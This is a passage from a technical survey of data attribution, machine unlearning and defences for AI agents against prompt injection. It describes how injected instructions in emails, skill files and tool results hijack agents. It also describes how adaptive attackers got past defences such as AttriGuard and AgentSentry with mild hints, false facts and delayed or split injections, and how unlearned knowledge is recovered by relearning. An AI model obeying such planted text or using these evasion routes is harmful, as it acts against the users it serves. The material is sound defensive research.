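Part of the difficulty is that training is random. Two runs on the same data give different models, and removing one example among many thousands usually changes the result much less than changing the random seed does. Suppose that removing an example raises the average test loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. A researcher would need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

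Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They compare the distribution of models trained with an example to the distribution of models trained without it, and find that common methods can approximate the distribution without it well. The effect of a single example becomes visible only over many training runs. On this view, a low correlation in a test with one run per deletion does not prove that the estimate is wrong, so the evidence in the first two columns of the table above is weaker.

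Their comparison resembles the one in differential privacy but is less demanding. Differential privacy limits the change in the probability of every event, whereas the linear datamodeling score deals with changes in the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one particular training point in a small regression task moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A document that made a model dangerous in one training run out of a hundred could likewise have little effect on the average.

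Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the examples that influence functions select are related to the behaviour in question. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, they also trained a model on the same corpus without the sentences that contained it. They kept the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. To focus on the property, they scored each sentence by how much more it influenced the correct answer than an incorrect alternative. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

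The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the right construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best methods reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. When the model had learned that Paris is the capital of France, most of the top sentences mentioned only Paris or only France. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods tested, but each model was trained only once, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

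A company looking for the source of a dangerous fact probably won't find it at the top of such a list. But a sentence without the property may still belong there. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn when to use "himself". Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it, then trained a new model without the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the Wikipedia corpus. In a control, they removed the same number of random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

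Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for every phenomenon and in all five starting models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences selected by a keyword search lowered it less. So the scores identify data that matters, including data that a search for the topic would miss. Dai and colleagues nevertheless interpret the scores as approximating the proximal Bregman response, not as predicting what retraining would do.

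### Differentiating through a single training run

Ilyas and Engstrom obtained far more accurate predictions by changing both the question and the method. They fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the trained model depends only on the data. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out if the data had been different. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through the training steps and adds up what each example contributed at each step, without assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss.

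A two-step run on the original ten records shows how it works. Suppose the clerk's program starts at 0 and at each step subtracts 0.05 times the sum of the ten gradients. It moves to 1, then to 1.5. At the first step, the 11 has a gradient of 0 − 11 = −11 and contributes 0.55, but the second step halves any difference in the value it starts from, so only 0.275 remains. At the second step, the 11 has a gradient of 1 − 11 = −10 and contributes another 0.5. The total is 0.775, so the predicted result without the 11 is 1.5 − 0.775 = 0.725. Running both steps again without the 11 gives 0.6975. The ordinary influence formula, which uses only the final value, predicts 0.55.

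With 1% of the data removed at random, MAGIC scored 0.96 on the image classifier and 0.97 on the language model. Its predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms. MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly but extrapolates from it in a straight line, so its predictions become less accurate as the share of data removed grows towards 20%.

Answering each question about the model with this method takes three to five times as much computation as training it. That is reasonable for one question about a small classifier (15 minutes on one processor) but not for thousands of questions about a large model. Training must also be smooth, meaning that slightly changing an example's weight only slightly changes the derivative. Many standard training procedures must be modified to meet this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the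 starting point, but the prediction then leaves out the data used in those steps. The language-model test covered only fine-tuning, so it gives no evidence about removing pre-training data.

The method also helps explain when the ordinary formula works. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, if the learning rate falls in a suitable way and some further conditions hold, differentiating through a long enough training run gives the influence formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The loss does not have to be bowl-shaped. In their test on a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

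### Higher-order effects and random directions

MAGIC adds up the effects of removing single examples, which can fail even when each effect is exact. Suppose the clerk publishes the highest value in a dataset with two 11s and eight 1s. Removing either 11 changes nothing, so the two effects sum to zero, but removing both lowers the answer from 11 to 1. Gunn points out that adding effects can be a poor approximation for worst-case removals even where it works for random ones, and that more computation does not reduce the error.

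Gunn's alternative uses higher-order terms. If w is the share of the 11's weight that the clerk has removed in the original dataset, the mean is

2 − 0.9w − 0.09w² − 0.009w³ − …

Setting w to 1 and stopping after the first, second or third power gives 1.1, 1.01 or 1.001. In the dataset with two 11s, the same cutoffs give 1.4, 1.08 or 1.016 for removing both. But a dataset with n examples has about n² second-order terms, one for each pair, so with trillions of examples nobody could store them all.

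Gunn's scheme stores random summaries of these terms instead:

1. Assign each training example i a random complex number ψᵢ, scaled so that the squared sizes of all the numbers add up to 1.
2. Run the training with a share zψᵢ of each example's weight removed, leaving z as an unknown. Every number in the run becomes a polynomial in z, cut off after some power s.
3. Store the final weights, which are also polynomials, and repeat the process for k different sets of random numbers.
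4. To predict an answer after a deletion, put the question to each stored model. The coefficient of each power of z mixes the effects of all the examples. Multiplying it by a factor that depends on the deleted examples' random numbers, and combining the results over all k sets, cancels the unwanted effects.

The cancellation is easiest to see for first-order effects. If the examples have effects g₁, g₂ and so on, the coefficient of z is g₁ψ₁ + g₂ψ₂ + …. Multiplying it by n times the complex conjugate of ψ₁ gives g₁ on average, because the products of different random numbers average to zero. The random numbers have to be complex because real ones cannot give the required cancellation at higher orders.

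The company can prepare the summaries once, before choosing its questions or the deletion set. It can later estimate how the model would answer a question about the pathogen if it had been trained without a given group of documents. As with MAGIC, the prediction is for a run with the same random choices as the original.

Gunn proves an error bound under an assumption called stability, which limits how large the higher-order terms can be. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the collection of all terms of order r, and let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The measured quantity is α-stable if, for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1,

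‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ.

For a chosen accuracy τ and failure probability q, the prediction after d deletions is then wrong by at most τ · α(4√d), with probability at least 1 − q. Preparation, storage and prediction need more compute or memory than ordinary training, storage and use, by a factor that grows roughly as log(1/q)/τ².

The function α may be infinite for some values of B, and the bound then sets no limit. Even for a mean of n records, α(4√d) is finite only if d is at most n/16, so the theorem covers up to 625 deletions from 10,000 records but none from ten. The published maximum does not meet the assumption in any useful sense, because it stays at 11 until the weight is all gone and then drops suddenly.

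The constants are also large. With the settings in Gunn's proof, τ = 0.1 and q = 1% require a k of about 80,000, which means about 80,000 training runs in polynomial arithmetic. Far fewer runs may be enough in practice, but the proof would not cover them.

Gunn describes the experiments as "extremely minimal". They use microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to generate names, trained for 1,000 steps on one name at a time. The terms shrank quickly enough as their order increased to suggest that the assumption holds for small numbers of deletions. In one test, Gunn deleted the 18 names containing the letter "x", predicted the model's loss on the name "max" using 500 random directions, and found that second- and third-order predictions were more accurate than first-order ones. Preparing 500 summaries takes much more computation than retraining such a model once, so the scheme saves work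 only for someone with many predictions to make. Gunn did not study how α grows with model or dataset size, which determines whether the bound would be meaningful for a large language model.

### Candidates for removal

The company with the pathogen document can use these methods to rank its training documents by their estimated influence on the model's answers about the pathogen. Experts can then read the highest-ranked documents, and the company can test the selection by retraining a smaller model without them. If an estimate is wrong, an expert wastes some time or the retraining shows that the selection missed something.

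A low influence estimate does not show that a document is harmless. An attacker who plants the same instruction in many documents can make each one look unimportant, just as removing one of two 11s from a list whose maximum is 11 leaves the maximum unchanged. A low estimate does not protect the hospital's patient either, since an observer might detect her record through a change that the estimate missed.

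A proved limit on the error would change this. The clerk could base a deletion certificate on his estimate of 1.1 only because he had such a limit and knew how much noise to add. For a language model, the EK-FAC and MAGIC estimates have no such limit, and Gunn's limit depends on a stability function that nobody has bounded. Until someone bounds it, the true effect may be large even when the estimate is zero, so an estimate of zero can't rule out a privacy attack or a surviving backdoor.

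## Tests of cleaning an agent's context

Rerunning an agent without some piece of its context often takes little compute, whereas retraining a model without some document usually takes too much to be practical. A researcher can take an ordinary task, plant an instruction in one of its emails, apply a method that cleans the context, and compare the result with a run on the original email. Several groups have built methods that try to reproduce the result of the clean run, and they rely on tests like this instead of a proof.

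### Removing suspected instructions

The most direct approach is context sanitization, which removes or rewrites part of a context so that the model acts as if that part had not been there. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, start from the fact that an injection works only if a model obeys it. They give the context to a small language model, order it to do whatever the context tells it to do, and let it produce a single token. Language models compute attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The tokens of an instruction that the model is obeying tend to have high weights. The rest of the method goes as follows:

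1. Score each token in the context by its average attention weight in the layer of the model where that average is highest.
2. Smooth the scores along the text, find the peaks, and merge peaks that are fewer than ten tokens apart.
3. Delete the highest-scoring group of tokens if its score exceeds a threshold.
4. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete, at most five times.

The more readily models obey an injection, the easier it is to find this way. Geng and colleagues tested the method on 100 tasks from each of six collections of long texts. These are the average task scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under the strongest of their hand-written attacks:

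| Task | Clean context | Injection, no defence | Injection, after PISanitizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about research papers | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Questions across several documents | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Summaries of government reports | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Summaries of news stories | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Next line of code | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Finding the right passage | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

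The share of injections that the model obeyed fell from between 27% and 97% to at most 1%. Scores returned almost to the clean baseline everywhere except on code, where Geng and colleagues suspect the method also deletes some legitimate text. The cleaned context still differed from the original, because on average the method deleted only 90% of the injected tokens, and about a fifth of what it deleted was legitimate. The model could also have given different answers and still earned the same average score.

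The clean baseline matters just as much when there is no attack. PISanitizer deleted less than one token on average from clean contexts and left all six scores unchanged. DataFilter, a model trained to rewrite text without its injections and designed for shorter texts, lowered the passage-finding score on clean contexts from 1.00 to 0.33.

Geng and colleagues also tried six attacks tailored to their method, using only the questions that span several documents. No attack succeeded more than 4% of the time, and the task score stayed between 0.54 and 0.58.

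Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, avoid generating any text during the cleaning. Their system, SONAR, uses a smaller model that reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For each sentence i in the untrusted text, let aᵢ be the probability that the user's request implies the sentence minus the probability that it contradicts it, and let cᵢ be the probability that the sentence contradicts the request. The suspicion score is

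qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ),

where z counts standard deviations from the document's own average. SONAR removes sentences whose score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean score, then removes neighbours that also fit the request badly or are closely tied to a removed sentence. A separate check catches sentences phrased as commands.

If no sentence stands out, SONAR removes the most suspicious one anyway. This will happen often in short texts, because with three sentences or fewer no score can lie 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In the main test, clean texts averaged 2.2 sentences, so removing one deletes nearly half of a typical text. Datta and colleagues report that on clean inputs the share of tasks carried out fell by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points across five models. But they measured whether the model did the right task, not whether its answer was correct, so they could have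 missed much of the harm.

SONAR did well against attacks. With Llama 3 8B, under 2% of injections succeeded in the main test, and at most 2.4% succeeded when Datta and colleagues designed attacks against their own method. The success rate was higher, at 15%, on the coding tasks of a second benchmark.

Both methods look for instructions, so if an email states a false account number for Alice's plumber without giving any instruction, neither method is designed to remove the number. An agent that had never read the email would not have it.

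### Editing what the model has stored

A sanitizer has to act before the model reads the text. If a developer learns only later that a passage was false or malicious, deleting it exactly from a transformer's context requires recomputing the numbers stored for all the text after it. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only the numbers stored for the passage and leaves the later numbers unchanged.

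To train the method, they run a model on the context without the passage and record its answer. They then train a small add-on, with about 0.6% as many weights as the model, to write replacement numbers that lead the unchanged model to the same answer. If the recorded answer consists of the tokens a₁ to a_N, the add-on learns to minimise

−Σₜ log P(aₜ | edited store, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

The replacement numbers therefore have to hide the passage and also offset the traces it left in everything after it.

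In the first test, Li and colleagues hid two sentences in irrelevant text, each giving a different value for the same random key, and erased the earlier one. The model should then give the later value when asked for the key. Qwen3-8B did so almost every time with either KVEraser or full recomputation, in contexts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Over that range, KVEraser's running time grew by 30%, while full recomputation's grew more than 17-fold.

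Shortcuts failed this test, especially in long contexts. One left the sentence that was supposed to be erased in the context and told the model to ignore it. So a model told to ignore something it has read can behave quite differently from one that never read it.

The add-on had trained on puzzles of this kind, so two further tests used new datasets. One used questions about long documents with misleading passages planted in them. The other tested an agent's choice of tools after malicious instructions were planted in a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a type of task. KVEraser gave more correct answers than any other shortcut in both tests. Full recomputation gave still more, but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long on the questions and 10.7 times as long on the choice of tools. Full recomputation is the clean run here, so the gap in accuracy directly measures how far KVEraser falls short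 of it.

Li and colleagues aim to reproduce the same behaviour, but not the same stored numbers. An observer who could inspect the stored numbers would see the difference at once, because there is still an entry for every erased token. An observer who sees only answers might also find a question that reveals remaining traces, because Li and colleagues tested only a limited set of questions. The method also needs someone to identify the passage to erase, and they tested it only on one continuous passage at a time.

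### Replaying the next step

Instead of cleaning what the agent works from, a developer can check each action before it happens. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of an email and her agent proposes a bank transfer. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, run the agent's model a second time on a copy of the context in which the email has less power to command. If the second run does not propose the transfer, their system blocks it. Each check has four steps:

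1. Copy the user's request and all the agent's earlier actions without changes.
2. Have a language model rewrite the emails, web pages and tool results. It turns code-like structures into prose and commands into reports, so that "send the file" becomes a statement that the text asks for the file. A stricter setting also weakens claims that some action is necessary.
3. Let the agent's model choose its next step from this copy.
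4. Allow the original tool call if the same call appears again. If the tool is the same but the details differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.

He and colleagues define the quantity they are after as the control effect of the untrusted text on a call c:

log P(c | actual context) − log P(c | context without the power to command).

This has the same form as the privacy loss in differential privacy, applied to a single tool call. If the agent would make the transfer 90% of the time with the real email and 1% of the time with a powerless one, the effect is ln 90, or about 4.5. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard relies on one replay, which shows only whether the agent made the call again.

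The replay also differs from a run in which the email never arrived, because it keeps the agent's earlier actions. Keeping them prevents small differences between two free runs from building up and causing false alarms. But if a harmful step gets through once, it becomes part of the history in every later replay.

He et al. tested AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on the AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench benchmarks. None of the four fixed types of attack succeeded. Without attacks, the defended agents completed about 3% fewer tasks than undefended ones, though Llama completed about 20% fewer travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. The defence used about twice as many tokens. CaMeL, which has a structural guarantee, also stopped every fixed attack, but it completed about 20% fewer tasks and used about five times as many tokens.

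The AgentDojo figures leave out 62 of 944 attack cases. In some of these, the attacker wanted only to change the agent's written answer. In others, the user had let the untrusted text determine the agent's actions, for example by telling the agent to complete whatever to-do list a file contained.

One comparison shows why He and colleagues use the rewritten text only for checking. In runs without attacks, GPT-4.1-mini completed 62% of tasks when it worked directly from the rewritten text, as it would after a sanitizer, and 71% when it worked from the original text and AttriGuard used the rewritten version for the replay.

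Fixed attacks are a weak test, because a real attacker can keep adjusting the text until it works. He and colleagues therefore built an automated attacker that knew how each defence worked, saw how it responded, and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. They compared AttriGuard in its stricter setting with PromptArmor, which has a language model remove injections, PIGuard, a trained detector, MELON, which replays the run with the user's request masked, and MetaSecAlign, which trains the agent's own model to resist. These are the shares of cases in which the attacker succeeded at least once:

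| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | not tested | 24.6% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| MELON | 82.0% | not tested |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against these defences at most 5% of the time on the same cases. AttriGuard's 6.6% for Gemini is four cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts gave the attacker no further successes.

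Every successful attack had the same goal of getting the agent to visit a certain website. Visiting a website can look like a sensible way to find out more for the user, so the attacker needed only a mild hint, which contained no command for the rewriting to weaken. An agent that had never seen the hint would have had no reason to visit the site.

### Cleaning the text and carrying on

When AttriGuard blocks a call, the malicious email stays in the context, next to a warning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, go a step further and clean the email, then let the agent continue from the cleaned version. To decide when this is necessary, their system replays the agent's next step under four conditions:

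| User's request | Untrusted text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Original |
| Replaced by an audit question | Original |
| Replaced by an audit question | Cleaned |
| Original | Cleaned |

The audit checks whether the untrusted text is meant to control the agent and, if so, which words do this and what action they call for. The system deletes those words to produce the cleaned text. It raises an alarm if cleaning the text, with the user's request unchanged, makes both the agent's proposed call and the action found by the audit disappear. It also compares the last three steps and keeps a record of suspicious actions, because some injections take effect only later. The system never carries out the tool calls proposed in the replays.

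AgentSentry, which continues from the cleaned text after an alarm, completed 92% of 560 office tasks under attack. A version that stopped the run at every alarm blocked the attacks equally well but completed only 55%.

Zhang and colleagues ran all 949 of AgentDojo's attack cases on each of three models, and no attack succeeded. The shares of tasks completed, in percent, were:

| Model | Clean, no defence | Clean, AgentSentry | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, AgentSentry |
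| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 76.3 | 50.4 | 74.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.2 | 75.3 | 40.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.6 | 80.4 | 57.7 | 82.5 |

Under attack, the defended agents come close to the clean baseline. Small differences between the attacked and clean columns mean little, because the attacked columns average three types of attack and weight the tasks differently. Defended agents took about twice as long as undefended ones, and AgentSentry intervened needlessly in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks.

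AttriGuard did worse in the same tests than in its developers' own tests. On average, 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and it raised false alarms in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor, used different models and did not exclude the 62 cases, so the set-up may explain some of the difference.

With no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate on a given model is at most 0.39%, with 95% confidence. That limit holds only for attacks drawn from the same mix. Zhang and colleagues also built 96 longer workflows, in which the injected text takes effect after a delay, passes through the agent's memory or arrives in several pieces. In these workflows, 11 attacks (11.5%) succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 succeeded against AttriGuard. A noninterference theorem would cover both sets of attacks, and any not yet devised, as long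 as its assumptions held.

They then designed 36 attacks against specific parts of their system. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two got past AgentSentry. Both presented a false value as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction to remove.

A benchmark also determines what the observer sees. AgentDojo records whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal and whether it finished the user's task. If an email made Alice's agent leave an awkward fact out of a summary, the agent could pass both checks even though Alice would receive a different summary than she otherwise would have.

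### Actions already taken

AgentSentry can restore a saved state any number of times because its replays have no effect outside the system. Restoring the agent's state after a real payment does not reverse the payment.

Few systems can deal with this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and found some form of rollback in 27. Rollback here includes restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last the rarest. To reverse an outside effect, the agent must have logged which stored records led to each action. Otherwise nobody can tell which actions to review when a record turns out to be malicious.

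With such a log, Alice could trace the payment back to the email and ask the bank for a refund. But the bank may refuse, and an attacker who has received her account number will still know it. Restoring the agent's memory to a checkpoint from before the payment could make matters worse, because the agent would have no record of the payment and might pay the same bill again. To avoid that, the agent has to keep a record that it would not have if the email had never arrived.

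## Experiments that match a model to one trained without the data

Retraining a model without the deleted data is practical only if the model is small, whereas rerunning an agent without part of its context is practical for larger models too. Several groups have therefore trained small models with and without certain data, to see how closely a model with the data deleted after training matches one that never saw it. Most of these experiments compare the models' outputs. However, a model that answers every question as the retrained model does may still be influenced by the deleted data.

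### Two students of one teacher

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this conclusion with a deletion method that no developer could use in practice, because it directly copies the answers of the counterfactual run. In their main experiment, they tried to remove the ability to read Korean. They trained two language models with 100 million weights each. They trained the reference model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle on the English alone.

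They then trained two students to imitate the oracle on both English and Korean text. One student started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. To measure the match, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the oracle gives the next token x the probability P(x) and the student gives it Q(x), the divergence is

Σₓ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. It fell close to zero for both students.

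Next, Lee and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could restore the Korean ability. They trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean that the reference model had been trained on. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each stage. The student that had started from the reference model learned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same gap appeared at every learning rate, and again in an experiment with larger models, where the permitted skills were addition and subtraction and the forbidden ones were multiplication and division.

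Small leftover differences in the outputs are an unlikely explanation, because both students matched the oracle closely and only one relearned fast.

### Same outputs, different weights

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input x by v and then by u, so its output is uvx. We can think of v as the knowledge of Korean stored in the model and u as how much that knowledge affects its output. Suppose two models both have u = 0, but one has v = 1 and the other has v = 0.1. Both output 0 for every input, so we can't tell them apart by querying them.

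Now an attacker trains each model to output 1 when the input is 1, by gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient for u is (uv − 1)v, which is −1 for the first model and −0.1 for the second. After one step, u is 0.1 in the first model and 0.01 in the second, and v is unchanged in both. The first model outputs 0.1 and the second outputs 0.001.

Fine-tuning the reference model to imitate the oracle probably works like setting u to zero. It corrects the outputs with little change to the weights and leaves most of what the model learned from the Korean text in place. Lee offers this explanation in a later essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, but without a formal argument for it. A student with random weights has no such structure to reconnect, and nothing in the oracle's answers would lead training to create one.

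A guarantee about outputs does not rule out the fast relearning, but a certificate about the weights would have ruled it out, because further training is post-processing of the weights.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues propose it for developers who have no oracle. They first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized one. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the new model resisted relearning better than the suppressed one, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

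The result depends on how well the first step worked. In the arithmetic experiment, a model treated with a method called MaxEnt had 1.3% accuracy on the forbidden problems and 80% on the permitted ones. With another method, RMU, the figures were 6.8% and 62%, and distillation helped less.

Distilling into random weights took as many training steps as the original training. The saving is in labelling, because the developer has to label less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a judgement on all of it. To reduce the compute as well, Lee and colleagues damage the suppressed model instead of discarding it. The student's starting weights are

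(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets the amount of damage and β the size of the noise. Distillation then repairs the permitted abilities. More damage makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

The method did less well on Gemma 2, a model with two billion weights, where the aim was to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Lee and colleagues had enough compute to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used in the original training. With α = 0.25, the model resisted relearning better than it did after ordinary unlearning, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of other methods. With α = 0.6, a value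 that had worked in the small experiments, the MMLU score fell from 55% to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Lee's essay goes further than the paper and suggests that nobody will find a method that both uses little compute and withstands a determined attacker. Gunn's theorem about retraining in disguise lends some support to the same conclusion for certified methods, but neither rules out a low-compute method designed for one way of training.

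### How fast a retrained model relearns

Many researchers now use relearning to test deletion. If a model regains the ability, that alone is weak evidence that deletion failed, because the oracle, which was first trained without the data, also learned Korean when later trained on it.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) shows that a test without a control can be misleading. Its attack on an image classifier that has forgotten a class uses no images. The attack feeds random vectors into the classifier's last layer and ranks them by how confidently that layer assigns them to one of the remaining classes. It keeps the labels of the vectors classified most confidently, gives those classified least confidently the label of the forgotten class, and retrains the last layer on these vectors.

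On CIFAR-10, this attack raised a retrained model's accuracy on the missing class, which it had never seen, from 0% to 33% on average. Features that separate the other nine classes evidently help to separate the tenth. Models from two unlearning methods, Bad Teacher and DELETE, recovered to about 96% and 95%, which suggests that they kept some information about the class. The model from a third method, SCRUB, recovered to 33%, the same as the retrained model. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained model's score for the same class from each result.

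Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, gave the attacker five real pictures of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until a model recognised at least 90% of new pictures of that class. Before the attack, all of these models had recognised almost none:

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
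| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The SSD and POUR-D models relearned the forgotten class faster than any retrained model and kept most of their other abilities, so they had probably retained something about the class. SCRUB's speed is much weaker evidence of retention. The SCRUB model had 0% accuracy on everything else, so it had probably started to put nearly every picture in the forgotten class.

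Yong and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations, the numbers that reach the last layer. On pictures of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models had a similarity of about 0.78 to 0.84, where 1 is the highest possible. Similarity to the retrained models was 0.60 for SSD and 0.09 for Amnesiac, yet Amnesiac was the only method whose models never recovered. An unusual representation therefore shows that a model differs from a retrained one, but not that an attacker can recover the deleted knowledge.

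An attacker may not need the deleted data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that a language model can recover deleted answers after fine-tuning on text that has the same sentence patterns as the deleted data but is about different people or things. Text about the same people or things with different sentence patterns did not have this effect. A company could therefore undo its own deletion by accident if it fine-tuned the model on harmless documents with those sentence patterns.

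### Facts in new words

Tests that only query a model can fail for the simpler reason that they use the wrong questions. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) ran nine open language models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, using five random seeds each. For each of the 45 combinations of model and seed, they trained the model on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to delete later and four to keep. They built the counterfactual model by repeating the same training without the four facts to be deleted. Across all combinations, they compared 820 deletion attempts.

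They measured a model's knowledge by its loss on the right answer, which is −ln p nats if the model gives that answer probability p. Lowering the loss by one nat multiplies p by e, or about 2.7. A difference in nats concerns the probability that a model gives to an answer, whereas ε concerns the probability of what a whole run produces.

A common way to judge a deletion is to compare the model with the retrained one on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung also asked about the same facts in new words. When the usual comparison rated a deletion as adequate, the model's loss on the reworded questions was on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts it had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. The models had stopped giving the answers to the familiar questions but retained the facts.

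### The noise in retraining

A measured difference is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two retrainings of the reference model. To measure this, Yang and Yeung retrained the reference three times in one cell for each of the five model families. In the middle family, 90% of the per-fact differences between retrainings were at most 0.93 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. Across the families, this 90th percentile ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats.

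Suppose a tester rejects any model whose loss on a deleted fact differs from the retrained model's by more than 0.3 nats. She would reject many models that had never seen the fact, because loss varies between retraining runs. To accept those models, she has to widen the limit to about the size of this variation, and then she can't detect a smaller trace of the fact in a single model. Averaging over many runs would reveal smaller effects, but a person who wants her record removed from a released model has only that one model.

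Other experiments suggest that many published comparisons use too few runs. *SUPREME* (2026) repeated image-unlearning tests with ten seeds. For one method, accuracy on the deleted pictures averaged 49 percentage points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Part of that spread came from deleting a different set of pictures each time. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) finds that repeating only the deletion step is not enough because the results also depend on the seed of the original training.

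Yang and Yeung's own first certificate failed for lack of such a check. It had three conditions:

- On new phrasings, the model must not know the deleted facts significantly better than facts it never learned.
- Its loss on the retained facts must be at most 0.5 nats.
- After somebody teaches it the deleted facts again, its outputs on other text must be within 0.5 nats of the original model's.

Only 3 of the 820 deletions passed, but the limits were impossible for almost any model to meet. The retrained model, which is the ideal result, passed in only 1 of the 45 cells. Even the original model, before any deletion, met the second condition in only 4 cells, because training had not taught it the retained facts well enough.

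When Yang and Yeung set the limits relative to the retrained model and the noise in each family, 38 deletions across 15 cells passed. Of these, 29 came from the Qwen family, where retraining was noisiest and the limits were therefore loosest. With the smallest family's noise as the limit everywhere, only 4 passed. The noise estimates are rough because they are based on three retrainings per family and four deleted facts per cell.

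They also built a model to cheat the tests. It retained all the facts, but a filter subtracted 10 from the output scores of the answers it was supposed to have forgotten before the model converted the scores into probabilities. In 12 of the 45 cells, it passed every test that relied on queries alone, though relearning would have exposed it at once.

### Slightly altered images

An observer can also vary a query by altering the deleted example itself. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, add a little noise to a deleted picture and compare how often two classifiers still give it the right label:

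r = P(unlearned model is right) / P(retrained model is right).

Hsu and colleagues call a ratio above 1 residual knowledge. In one experiment they deleted half the pictures of one CIFAR-10 class. A retrained model still recognised about 90% of those pictures because it had learned from the other half, so the comparison with a retrained model matters here too. When they added noise too slight for a person to notice, over 7% of the deleted pictures showed residual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone left the ratio about as high as in the original model. They reduced it by also training the model to misclassify altered copies of the deleted pictures.

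The gap they describe in formal certificates is very small when the certificate is about the weights. Searching for a revealing alteration is post-processing, so the (ε, δ) bound covers it. Their theorem concerns one particular unlearned model and one particular retrained model, which may be distinguishable at 2ε instead of ε with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). This probability is about 3 in 100,000 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

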